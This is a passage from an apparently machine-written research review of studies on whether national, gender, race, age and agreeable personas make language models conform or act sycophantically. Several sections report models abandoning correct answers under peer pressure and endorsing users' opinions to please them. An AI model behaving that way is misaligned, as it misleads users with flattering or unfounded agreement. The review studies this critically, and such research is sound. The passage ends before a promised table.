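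In the experiment, agents with national personas gave way to a group, but the published rates combine all the nationalities, so they don't show whether collectivist personas gave way more. Baltaji and colleagues didn't run the same discussions without personas, so we can't tell whether a national persona made GPT-3.5 more or less likely to yield. Measuring conformity by the agents' private final answers may also miss the behavior that collectivism should affect most. Bond and Smith expected people in collectivist cultures to agree in public more often while privately keeping their own opinion, and an agent that did so would count as unchanged.

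### Does a national persona have the country's values?

If collectivist values make people conform, a national persona can conform for the same reason only if it expresses those values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether personas express such values. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, a large survey of beliefs in many countries. Each persona had a real respondent's country, age, religion, work and other details, along with a position on each of two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression.

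Pairs of personas from different cultures then discussed subjects such as remote work and unemployment benefits, over about 4,000 conversations. The cue again described the model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemma-4-E4B. More than half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2 to 7 percent drifted substantially later. For some models, removing the demographic details made the personas more faithful to their assigned values, so details such as country and religion may sometimes have interfered with expressing those values.

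The low rate of drift is weak evidence of independence. Each persona faced one partner at a time instead of a majority, and a persona that never expressed its assigned values could hardly drift from them. Likewise, if Nigerian and Swedish personas conformed equally, an experimenter would need to know whether their values had differed at the start.

Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tried to build in cultural differences more directly by adjusting the personality traits of simulated employees from six nations in line with Hofstede's scores. A model then read an account of each employee's working days and rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety, which is the feeling that one can take risks such as speaking up. The cultural cue described the employee whose feelings the model had to estimate.

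Differences between nations matched the direction predicted by Hofstede's scores in up to 75 percent of cases. Chance would give about 50 percent, but the personas also already had traits based on those scores. Power distance consistently affected psychological safety and creativity. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no differences between cultures, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B showed large ones.

So a larger model will not necessarily produce larger cultural differences, and an experimenter who tested only one of these two models could reach the wrong conclusion about language models in general. These results don't show which model was more realistic, because Vaid and Whillans checked the direction of the cultural differences but not their size. They also didn't measure conformity. Psychological safety is relevant to whether someone speaks up against a group, but a low rating for it is not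 the same as yielding to the group.

### When the country describes the user

A prompt can also state the user's country. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a disagreement with a manager. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", while others gave no country. The prompts were in English or the local language. Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey data from ten countries.

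The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey data predicted. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Stating the country in the prompt moved the advice further toward collectivism than using the local language did. When the prompt already stated the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. The switch did not significantly change GPT-5.4's advice.

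Japan was the exception to the overall pattern. It had the most individualist score in the survey data, 4.07, compared with 3.52 for the United States. Yet the models gave Japanese users advice that was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey data predicted. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an old stereotype of Japan from their training data.

That may be right, but the size of the error depends on which survey is used. The score of 4.07 comes from questions about topics such as divorce, religion, gender roles and authority. Someone can accept divorce, have no religion and still dislike contradicting colleagues. Hofstede's older score puts Japan near the middle of his scale, and Japanese Asch experiments have produced conflicting results. A Japanese persona that conformed much more than an American one would match a common stereotype, but the human evidence for such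 a large difference is weak.

These results are about advice to users, and a model may treat a user from Japan differently from how it plays a Japanese person. The advice was most individualist on marriage and women's careers, but more deferential than the survey data predicted on whether to challenge a manager. A persona's country could therefore affect its behavior differently in a family argument, an Asch experiment and an office.

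### When only the language changes

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, varied the language of a whole simulation. Ten agents lived in a residential facility under an authority figure while events became increasingly coercive over 15 turns. Fukui instructed some or all of the agents, always in English, to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people, and measured how the group's behavior changed as more agents received this instruction. The cue was the language rather than an assigned nationality, although the translated personas also had local names.

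Fukui used keyword counts to calculate a "collective pathology" score, which rose with private monologue and sexual content and fell with protective speech. In the first study, which had 150 runs, giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire". When Fukui later repeated the comparison with three models, the backfire did not appear in all of them.

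About 89 percent of protective statements in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 percent in English. The English statements more often defended a particular person or suggested changing the procedure. The Japanese share was nearly the same whether all the agents had received the safety instruction or none had, so the instruction can't have caused the high share. It seems to come from how the model writes Japanese dialogue in this situation.

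Results from 16 languages don't support collectivism as the explanation for this pattern, because individualism did not predict the direction of the effect. The instruction raised the pathology score most in Dutch, Italian and French, whose main countries score high on individualism. It lowered the score strongly in Russian and Turkish, whose main countries score lower on individualism.

Power distance did somewhat better at predicting how much the safety instruction raised a second score, which increases when agents produce both more protective speech and more private monologue. The correlation was 0.47, but with only 16 languages, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be near zero.

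None of these scores measures how often agents yielded. The agents had no correct answer to abandon, and an appeal to harmony can be a way to resist an abuser as well as to avoid a confrontation. Keyword counts are also hard to compare across languages, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. Fukui's results are a good reason to control for language in conformity experiments, but they don't show that models conform more in Japanese.

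### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested matched national personas on an Asch task and compared the results with human data by country. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested current models but did not assign them nationalities. Soffer and colleagues varied group membership by color, by model family and by whether the peers were humans or AI systems.

The experiment would not be hard to run. The personas could all be students of the same age and sex, differing only in nationality. Each would answer the same questions twice, once alone and once after seven scripted peers had answered. The questions would have to be ones the model is somewhat uncertain about.

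The experimenter would also have to state the peers' nationality. Soffer and colleagues cite a human experiment from 1990 in which conformity was 32 percent with no group labels, 58 percent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8 percent when it belonged to another. A Japanese persona might yield to Japanese peers and ignore American ones. Running the test with compatriots, foreigners and peers of unstated nationality would show whether it does. Running each version in English and in the local language would separate the effect of nationality from that of language.

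The personas should also vary within each country. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026), for example, drew its agents from a distribution with the country's Hofstede score as its average and an assumed spread, and followed the design of human experiments. A conformity experiment could do the same, as long as the persona descriptions don't dictate the answer. A version that states only the nationality would show what the model infers by itself.

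Countries where individualism and power distance predict different levels of conformity would be especially useful to test. France and Belgium score fairly high on both traits, and human Asch data exist for the two countries. If French personas conformed about as much as American ones, individualism would be the better explanation. If they conformed much more, the model's responses might not distinguish agreement with equals from deference to superiors.

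The likely results would mean different things:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Conformity rises with collectivism about as much as in people | The model reproduces the average human difference, though individuals may still be too alike |
| It rises several times as steeply | The personas are caricatures |
| All nationalities conform equally | The personas lack the relevant values, or the model's usual behavior outweighs them |
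| A few countries with a reputation for conformity stand out, whatever their human data | The model follows national stereotypes |
| Differences appear only in local languages | Language has the effect, and the stated nationality adds little |
| Collectivist personas yield more only to compatriots | The model distinguishes the persona's own group from outsiders, as some Japanese participants did |

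A realistic difference between national personas would be small. If Japanese personas yielded 9 percentage points more than American ones, an experimenter would need to ask each persona about 600 questions alone and another 600 under pressure to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That would compare only two countries. To test whether collectivism predicts conformity, the experimenter would have to include many countries, measure how steeply conformity rises with collectivism, and compare that slope with Bond and Smith's.

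Their data are also decades old and come from people who were together in person. New human participants should therefore take the same written test in each country. Both people and personas could give one answer that their peers will see and another in private, since collectivism may affect public answers more than private ones.

The same personas should also go through a version of Milgram's experiment. Human obedience has no clear relationship with collectivism, so a steep rise in obedience among collectivist personas would be a warning sign even if their Asch results looked realistic.

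## Do gender, race and age personas change how readily a model yields?

Persona prompts often state a gender, race or age, and stereotypes link all three to deference. The evidence for these links in humans is much weaker than the stereotypes suggest, so a model that follows the stereotypes would exaggerate real differences or show differences that don't exist in people.

### Gender, race and age in human experiments

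Human experiments partly support the common belief that women conform more than men, finding a small difference in some settings and none in others. A 1981 review by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Linda Carli found that women were somewhat easier to influence, most clearly when a group could see their answers. Bond and Smith also found more conformity in Asch experiments with a larger share of women.

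Later work mostly finds no difference between the sexes. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covered 48 articles published since 2004 and concluded that most recent studies show no significant sex difference. Few studies looked for one, though. Of the 78 studies checked in the review, 64 did not mention gender. *Sex differences in social influence* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 1981) found no sex difference in 28 experiments on social learning.

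The setting can affect whether men and women conform differently. In one American study in Capuano and Chekroun's review, a scenario about attracting a partner made men conform less and women conform more, while a scenario about protecting oneself made both conform more. A Japanese experiment used special glasses to make one person in each group see lines of a different length, so no actors were needed. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication of Asch, reports that the 16 women in that experiment conformed about as much as Asch's subjects and the 10 men did not conform at all. Ten men are too few to generalize from, and boys did conform in a later study that used the same method with children aged six and seven.

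Blass's review of Milgram's obedience paradigm found that nearly all the studies comparing men and women reported similar obedience. A simulation like that of Aher and colleagues would therefore be unrealistic if characters titled "Ms." went to 450 volts far more often than those titled "Mr."

There is almost no human data on race and conformity to compare models with. One experiment in Capuano and Chekroun's review tested 132 American four-year-olds and found no ethnic difference in conformity.

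Klein (1972) found that older adults conformed more than young adults in judgments of what they saw, while Pasupathi (1999) found that they conformed less. *Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* (Su, Garvert and colleagues, 2024) cites both results, and its own experiment suggests that the effect of age depends on who is doing the influencing. In the experiment, 76 adults aged 18 to 36 and 78 aged 60 to 80 chose between a small payment today and a larger one later. They then learned the preferences of two other people, one more impulsive than themselves and one more patient, and chose again. The older group moved further toward the impulsive person than the young group, but the two groups responded about equally to the patient one.

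Other recent studies suggest that people become more independent with age. *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults* studied 220 people aged 11 to 35 and found that older participants were less likely to change a charitable donation after seeing what others gave. *Adult age-related differences in susceptibility to social conformity pressures* (Castrellon, Zald and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people gave in to everyday temptations when others around them were doing so, and concluded that people get better at resisting conformity pressure throughout adulthood.

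### Two agents who disagree

In *From Single to Societal*, the most detailed test of gender and race personas, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) paired two copies of the same model, gave only one a persona, and made the two disagree. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, using five gender personas (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four race personas (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic).

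In the first task, the agents worked together on 455 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. One agent started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. Each then saw the other's reasoning and answered again. In the second task, one agent tried to talk the other out of its position on one of 854 claims about political, ethical and social issues, such as whether the police should have to wear body cameras.

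Li and colleagues had models generate the opening answers in advance and gave every persona the same ones, so a persona could not win simply by opening with a better argument. They also ran each case both ways, with the persona starting out right and starting out wrong, or for the claim and against it. The agents knew each other's personas.

They then measured two things for each persona p:

T(p) = (1/N) Σ 1[the agent without a persona adopts p's position in case i]

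I(p) = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[p adopts the other agent's position in case i]

N is the number of cases, and the expression in square brackets equals 1 when true and 0 when false. T is trustworthiness, the share of cases in which the persona persuades its partner. I is insistence, the share in which the persona does not yield, so 1 − I is its yielding rate. For example, a persona that switches to its partner's answer in 546 of 910 cases has an insistence of 1 − 546/910, or 40 percent.

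Adding a persona changed trustworthiness by 5.3 percentage points on average and insistence by 4.3 points, compared with a pair in which neither agent had one. The gap between the highest and lowest persona in a set averaged 6.7 points for trustworthiness and 4.7 for insistence. These averages measure the size of the differences but not their direction, so they don't show which personas yield more readily.

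### Which personas keep their answers?

Li and colleagues conclude that man and White personas are less insistent than others. The scores support this only in part. These are the insistence rates on the science questions:

| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 59.2% | 42.8% |
| Woman | 20.9% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| Man | 20.5% | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| White | 14.7% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
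| Black | 13.8% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| Hispanic | 15.7% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 48.1% | 44.2% |

The man persona yielded slightly more often than the woman persona in all three models, the reverse of the human tendency, but the differences were only 0.4 to 1.6 points. If the roughly 910 cases per persona were independent, the margin of error on these differences would be 3 to 5 points. The true margin is probably smaller because every persona got the same questions, but a gap of 0.4 points is still negligible.

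On the disputed claims, which of the five gender personas was least insistent depended on the model. It was the man persona in DeepSeek and the woman persona in GPT-4o (30.1 percent, against 30.9 for the man) and Gemini (60.4 percent, against 63.0). The effect of race was also inconsistent. The White persona yielded most on the science questions in Gemini and DeepSeek, but it was the most insistent race persona on the disputed claims in Gemini.

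Whether Gemini had a persona mattered more than which persona it had. On the science questions, every race persona lowered its insistence by at least 11 points, while the most and least insistent race personas were only 6.4 points apart. An experimenter who tested only a White persona against no persona might wrongly conclude that being White made the model yield.

Saturation also limits GPT-4o's results. Without a persona, the model already abandoned its position in 83 percent of the science cases, and 76 percent of the time even when its own answer was right, so a persona could not make it much more compliant.

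The scores also do not separate yielding to a partner from changing an answer for other reasons, since no persona reconsidered its answer alone. Li and colleagues did test each persona on the questions without a partner. They report that accuracy was fairly stable, and therefore attribute the bias to the interaction rather than to competence. That argument is reasonable for trustworthiness in Gemini, where the gender personas differed by 10.8 points in trustworthiness and only 2.2 in accuracy. It is weak for insistence, because in GPT-4o and DeepSeek, for both gender and race, the personas differed more in accuracy without a partner than in insistence on the same science questions.

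### Which personas win others over?

The results for trustworthiness are clearer. The White persona was the least persuasive race in every model and both tasks, and the man persona was the least persuasive gender in four of the six combinations. This table gives the share of cases in which a persuader changed the mind of an agent without a persona:

| Persuader | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
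|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

Li and colleagues describe this as distrust of advantaged groups and compare it to the public's declining trust in elites. But the White persuader did only 1.5 to 3.7 points worse than one with no persona, while the Black persuader did 6.7 to 9.6 points better. Most of the gap comes from the models yielding more often to the other groups. The man persona also persuaded slightly more often than no persona in all three models, though less often than the woman persona.

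The choice of claims may explain part of this. Li and colleagues removed claims explicitly about race or gender, but kept some on which a speaker's background could still seem relevant, such as those about policing and punishment. A model might treat a Black speaker's view of police cameras as coming from experience. This cannot explain why White personas also had the least influence on physics and chemistry questions, though the gaps there were smaller in GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

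The absolute rates should also be read with caution. Gemini and DeepSeek rarely changed position in the first round of a normal discussion, so for these single-round tests Li and colleagues told the agent to state its position without giving reasons, which made the agent much easier to persuade.

### Do personas favor their own group?

When both agents had personas, how often one yielded depended on both its own insistence and how much the other was trusted. On the disputed claims in DeepSeek, the man persona (the least insistent) adopted the view of the woman persona (the most trusted) in 78.8 percent of cases. The trans woman persona (the most insistent) adopted the view of the non-binary persona (the least trusted) in 71.8 percent.

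Agents also yielded more often to partners who shared their persona. On the disputed claims, the conformity rate in every model was 3 to 12 percentage points higher between agents with matching personas than the average for all pairs. The largest gap was for race in Gemini, where the rate was 46.0 percent between matching personas and 33.7 percent overall. On the science questions, the effect was weaker, averaging 1.3 points, and Gemini agents with race personas conformed slightly less to partners of their own race.

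People also conform more to a majority from their own group, according to an Asch replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina that Capuano and Chekroun include. But the favoritism in models need not involve any belief about race or gender. Soffer and colleagues produced a similar effect with meaningless color labels, so a shared word may be enough to cause it.

The wording of the prompts is another possible reason. An agent playing a woman and talking to another woman had to consider "your answer" and "the woman's answer". Both phrases could describe its own answer, so the model may have been more likely to confuse the two. Replacing "the woman" with a name would test this.

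### Longer discussions and larger groups

Li and colleagues then extended the discussions to five rounds and added agents, comparing only man with woman personas and White with Black personas. After five rounds on the science questions, agents were on average 8 percent more likely to settle on the woman's original answer than on the man's.

One published Gemini discussion shows how this can happen. A woman persona and a man persona discussed how much lighter a proton-like particle would be under a certain symmetry. The woman persona began with the right answer and the man persona with a wrong one. In the first round each adopted the other's answer, so both conformed by the formulas above. By the third round they had agreed on the right answer. When Li and colleagues swapped the opening answers, the pair settled on the wrong one, which the woman persona had started with this time. Li and colleagues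 chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the woman persona's opening answer prevailed regardless of whether it was right.

By the fifth round on the disputed claims, Black agents had persuaded White agents more often than White agents had persuaded Black agents. The gap was nearly 10 percentage points in GPT-4o and Gemini, and 24 points in DeepSeek. In Gemini, it grew to 27 points as the number of persuaders rose. These gaps combine the effects of the persuader's race and the listener's race, since both change when the roles are reversed.

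The science questions show that a bias seen in pairs may not survive in a group. In these tests, half the agents were White and began with one answer, and the other half were Black and began with another. Here is how often the groups that reached agreement chose the right one:

| Model and group size | White agents began with the right answer | Black agents began with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
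| GPT-4o, two agents | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, six agents | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, two agents | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, six agents | 71.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, two agents | 61.1% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, six agents | 67.5% | 73.7% |

When the group grew from two agents to six, the Black agents' advantage stayed about the same in GPT-4o, shrank in DeepSeek, and reversed in Gemini, where the White agents had more influence. So a result from two agents can mislead someone designing a team of six, even with the same model and questions.

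### Gender in moral debates and elections

Two other experiments measured influence in different ways, and neither found a consistent gender effect across models. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), personas argued about 131 everyday moral dilemmas, debating whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. Each persona had an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and one personality trait. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

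Liu and colleagues paired personas that initially disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds. After each turn, the speaker rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 to 5, and the debate ended once the two ratings were similar. The measure closest to insistence was the self-alignment rate, the share of debates ending in agreement in which a persona ended with its original answer. This rate excludes deadlocked debates, where both sides were most stubborn.

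Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. For gender, GPT-4o's results matched human research in which men show more confidence when they try to persuade others, while Llama and Qwen showed the opposite.

The other experiment is unusual because it compared simulated groups directly with human ones. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) recruited 748 people for *To Mask or to Mirror* and put them in groups of four, balanced between men and others. Each group discussed how to survive a shipwreck. Members then rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and elected a leader from the two most willing. Some groups saw one another's names and pronouns, while others saw only animal aliases such as "Bear".

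Men and others did equally well on the survival task, but men were more willing to lead. The groups elected a man as leader 65 percent of the time when they could see gender and 55 percent when they could not.

Qian and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku the human participants' profiles and had them read the human discussions before voting. With all three models, the simulated men were also more willing to lead than the simulated women. When Gemini could see gender, it chose the same leader as the human group 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Claude matched the human choices less often, but usually elected the member who had done best on the task.

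The simulated people never talked to one another, and nobody tried to change their answers, so this experiment did not measure yielding. Willingness to lead is still relevant, because a model that writes men as more assertive might also make them harder to sway. But the profiles included survey answers as well as gender, so the models may have picked up the difference from what real men and women had written about themselves.

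### Why might man personas yield more?

Man personas were more insistent in GPT-4o and Gemini when the subject was a disputed claim, but not on the science questions, so the models weren't simply following the stereotype of the assertive man. The elections suggest that models associate men with leadership, so the stereotype may be present without affecting whether a persona changes its answer to a physics problem.

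Another possible explanation is training against bias. Developers train chat models not to demean disadvantaged groups, and a model might overcorrect by giving those groups' opinions more weight. This fits the trustworthiness results, in which Black, Hispanic and Asian personas gained more than White personas lost. It also fits Claude's elections, in which Claude chose men 57 percent of the time when it could see gender and 73 percent when it saw only aliases. Seeing gender may have prompted a correction. But the two percentages come from different human groups, and neither experiment compared a model before and after this training.

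Overcorrection is a weaker explanation for why a model given a man persona would itself give way, since its partner in the main test had no gender or race to defer to. Li and colleagues suggest a parallel with research showing that people with more resources find it safer to trust others. But that research is about general trust rather than changing one's answer, and a language model has no resources at risk.

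The system prompt may have contributed too. It told each agent that its responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of its persona, so the model's answers could reflect assumptions about how much a woman or a Black person knows about chemistry. Common prejudices about scientific ability would have made those personas yield more, but on the whole they did not. The instruction still had large effects of some kind. DeepSeek's accuracy with a gender persona differed by 18 points on average from its accuracy without one, compared with a difference of 4.4 points between genders.

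Rerunning the test without that sentence would take little work. Another useful version would signal gender and race through names, since Lutz and colleagues found that names produce less stereotyped answers than labels do. If the man persona's slightly lower insistence disappeared, the prompt would have caused it.

### Age personas

There is much less evidence on age than on gender or race. Li and colleagues did not vary age, and Qian and colleagues analyzed their elections by gender. The evidence on age therefore comes from the debates by Liu and colleagues, which used personas aged 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60.

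In those debates, personas aged 40 were less persuasive and less confident than those aged 20 or 60. Liu and colleagues relate this to research suggesting that older adults hold firmer moral principles. That might explain why 60-year-old personas were more persuasive and confident than 40-year-old ones, but not why 20-year-old personas were too. Older personas also blamed the narrator slightly more in their judgments before the debate.

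The 500 personas came from about 10,800 possible combinations of traits. Each age had only about 100 personas, which also differed in ideology, personality and all their other traits. Each persona debated a single opponent over a question with no right answer. The debates are therefore weak evidence about whether an older persona would join a wrong majority, and no evidence about whether it would obey an authority.

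A direct test would also need better human data. Klein and Pasupathi found opposite effects of age, so a 70-year-old persona that conforms more than a 25-year-old one would match only one of their findings. Researchers would first have to give the same written questions to young and old people. They would also need personas over 60, because the human studies that found age differences mostly compared young adults with people in their sixties and seventies.

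## Do agreeable personas give way more to other people's opinions?

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait we would most expect to affect conformity, but the evidence from people is thin and mixed.

### Personality and conformity in people

Few researchers have measured the Big Five and then put the same people under group pressure. In a 2017 study, Kosloff and colleagues had 102 female students say publicly how funny they found some unfunny cartoons. *The power of social influence* reports that the students who conformed most were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, while extraversion and openness made no difference. This cluster of traits is known as stability, and Capuano and Chekroun list its link with conformity for face-to-face groups but not for online ones. In a much older study of 50 people, Richard Crutchfield found that capable, self-assertive people conformed less,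 but found no substantial link between conformity and neuroticism.

*The power of social influence* (Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader) replicated Asch's task and measured subjects' Big Five personality traits. At the University of Bern, each subject sat fifth in a row of six. The other five worked for the experimenters and gave the same wrong answer on six of the ten trials. Of the 202 subjects analyzed, those who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer followed the group in 25 percent of those six trials, and the others did so in 33 percent.

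Subjects then answered five yes-or-no political questions after hearing the others answer. Some heard everyone say yes and some heard everyone say no. On average, the group's answer changed the share of subjects who said yes by 38 percentage points. For example, 72 percent wanted trade unions to have more power when the group said yes, compared with 29 percent when it said no.

A questionnaire measured each of the five traits with two questions. People who scored higher on openness conformed less, giving significantly fewer wrong answers about the lines. Agreeableness and the other three traits had no significant relationship with the number of wrong answers, and neither did intelligence, self-esteem or the need for approval. Franzen and Mader call the openness result puzzling and say others must replicate it before anyone relies on it.

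Their experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect of agreeableness. With 202 people, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.2. Given how much these subjects varied, a correlation of that size would mean that the more agreeable half followed the group roughly 8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable half. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed, especially since each trait was measured with only two questions.

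### 275 personas and 4,950 opinions

The largest test of agreeable personas looked at sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's view because the user holds it. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

Researchers wrote 275 short character descriptions without labeling any character agreeable or disagreeable. One character was a private equity partner who buys failing manufacturers and strips their assets. Another was a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse.

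Each model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire fitted each character. Ten statements covered each of four traits: trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Half the statements described an agreeable person and half a disagreeable one. Shah and colleagues reversed the scores for the disagreeable statements and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

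In the sycophancy test, every persona responded to 4,950 opinions on 33 topics, such as parenting, immigration and conspiracy theories. Each prompt stated an opinion and asked for agreement, typically with "Don't you agree?" The model had to begin its reply by agreeing, disagreeing, partially agreeing or partially disagreeing. A persona's sycophancy rate was its average score, with 1 for agreement, 0.5 for either partial answer and 0 for disagreement.

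In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas had significantly higher rates. This table shows six of the models, with the personas split at the median agreeableness score:

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with sycophancy | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 46% |
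| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 39.4% | 41.8% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 61.6% | 56.7% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 39% |

Shah and colleagues report a mean effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.757 across the nine models. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two halves' averages divided by the standard deviation among personas, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. Their figures are not fully consistent. The nine values in the results average 0.80, not 0.757, and the value for SmolLM3 is 2.33 in the introduction but 0.46 in the results.

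Across the nine models, the more agreeable half of the personas agreed with users only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than the less agreeable half. This difference is small in practice, but *d* is large because personas run on the same model differed so little from one another.

Of the other four models, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with virtually everything whatever its persona, so a more agreeable persona had little room to increase its agreement. In Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable personas tended to give way less. Shah and colleagues tested only for a positive link, so they report these three models as not showing one, but the negative correlations are significant by an ordinary two-sided test. The researchers suggest that larger models may resist the effect of agreeableness, because GPT-OSS was the largest they tested. But it was the only model with more than 8 billion parameters,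 so its result could equally come from the way OpenAI trained it. The reversal in GPT-OSS was also only 1.5 percentage points.

A more basic problem with treating these rates as a measure of yielding is that Shah and colleagues did not ask what each persona thought before it heard the user's opinion. A persona that agreed may already have held the same view. For example, one prompt includes the claim that people who discuss their mental health at work only want attention. A ruthless executive might accept that without giving way to the user, while a kind therapist would probably reject it. Franzen and Mader avoided this problem by having the group answer yes in front of some participants and no in front of others. Testing each persona with both an opinion and its opposite would avoid it in models.

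### Most personas agreed less than the model without one

More agreeable personas agreed more often than less agreeable ones, but adding an agreeable persona usually did not make a model agree more. Llama 3.1 8B shows how both can be true:

1. Without a persona, the model had a sycophancy rate of 36 percent.
2. With a persona, its rate averaged 5 percent, so the typical persona lowered it by 31 points.
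3. The more agreeable half of the personas averaged 9 percent. That was higher than the other half's 1 percent, but still 27 points below the model without a persona.

In all nine models with a positive link, even the more agreeable half of the personas agreed with users less than the model did without a persona. Among the other four models, personas made no difference in Qwen 3 0.6B, raised the agreement rate by 1 to 3 points in GPT-OSS and Yi, and raised it by 22 points in Gemma.

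Shah and colleagues combine this change with agreeableness in what they call the trait-truthfulness gap:

TTG = (S − S₀) × (1 + A)

S is the persona's sycophancy rate, S₀ is the model's rate without a persona, and A is the persona's agreeableness from 0 to 1. A negative value means the persona agreed with users less than the model did without it. Shah and colleagues place personas below −0.1 in a "truthful" zone and those above 0.1 in a "deceptive" one. Llama's average was −0.43, with 99 percent of personas in the truthful zone. Gemma's was 0.34, with 95 percent in the deceptive zone.

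These names imply more than the measure shows. The prompts concerned matters of opinion, so a persona that disagreed was not necessarily more truthful. Weighting the change by agreeableness also distorts the comparison when the change is negative. Suppose a model agrees 40 percent of the time without a persona and 10 percent of the time with either of two personas, whose agreeableness is 0.2 and 0.8. Their scores are −0.36 and −0.54, so the more agreeable persona looks more truthful even though both agreed equally often. Reporting the change in sycophancy and the agreeableness score separately is clearer.

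It is uncertain why personas lowered sycophancy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a detailed character anchors the model's behavior. A character with a job and a history may also have opinions that give it grounds to disagree, while a default assistant has been shaped by raters who often prefer agreeable replies. Most models also scored the personas slightly below the middle of the agreeableness scale, but that can't be the whole explanation, since even the more agreeable half were less sycophantic than the baseline. A control persona with a name and an occupation but no personality traits would help show whether any character has this effect.

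### Agreeing with a user and following a majority

Agreeableness may not make a model more conformist, even if it makes the model more sycophantic. A user who asks "Don't you agree?" is requesting agreement, and the model is there to help that user. In the Asch-style test by Soffer and colleagues, nobody asked the model to agree with its seven peers, and the question had a correct answer.

The pressures also differ in how much evidence they provide. A user's stated preference is little evidence that it is right, but seven people independently reaching the same answer would normally be good evidence. A model that trusts others' judgment might therefore follow the seven and ignore the user, while one that mainly tries to please might do the opposite. Agreeableness includes both trust and a wish to avoid conflict, so it could affect how a model responds to either pressure.

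There is some evidence that models have distinct internal representations of different reasons for agreeing, even when the replies look alike. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) put a Gemma-2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure and used persona prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the prompt 57.8 percent of the time, while one given the model's internal activity was always right.

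Any different prompts would produce some internal differences, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test without persona prompts, using situations that suggested each motive. The second kind of classifier was still right 96.7 percent of the time. They did not test whether a persona that agrees with one user also follows a group, but their results are a reason not to assume that it does.

### Agreeable personas among peers

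Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) come closer to an Asch experiment in *When Order Matters*. They had three agents debate multiple-choice questions. Two were copies of a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, and the third was a stronger model, either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash. In each of four rounds, the stronger agent answered last, after seeing the other two agents' answers. The majority's final answer became the group's answer.

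Xu and colleagues also had each model answer alone under the same persona. Where the two sides' separate answers differed and the group chose one of them, they counted which side had prevailed. Without personas, the stronger agent prevailed in 58.8 percent of cases when it spoke last, compared with 79.8 percent when it spoke first. The table shows how personas changed this, averaged over ten pairings of models and four sets of questions. Each figure is the change in influence, in percentage points, of the side that received the persona:

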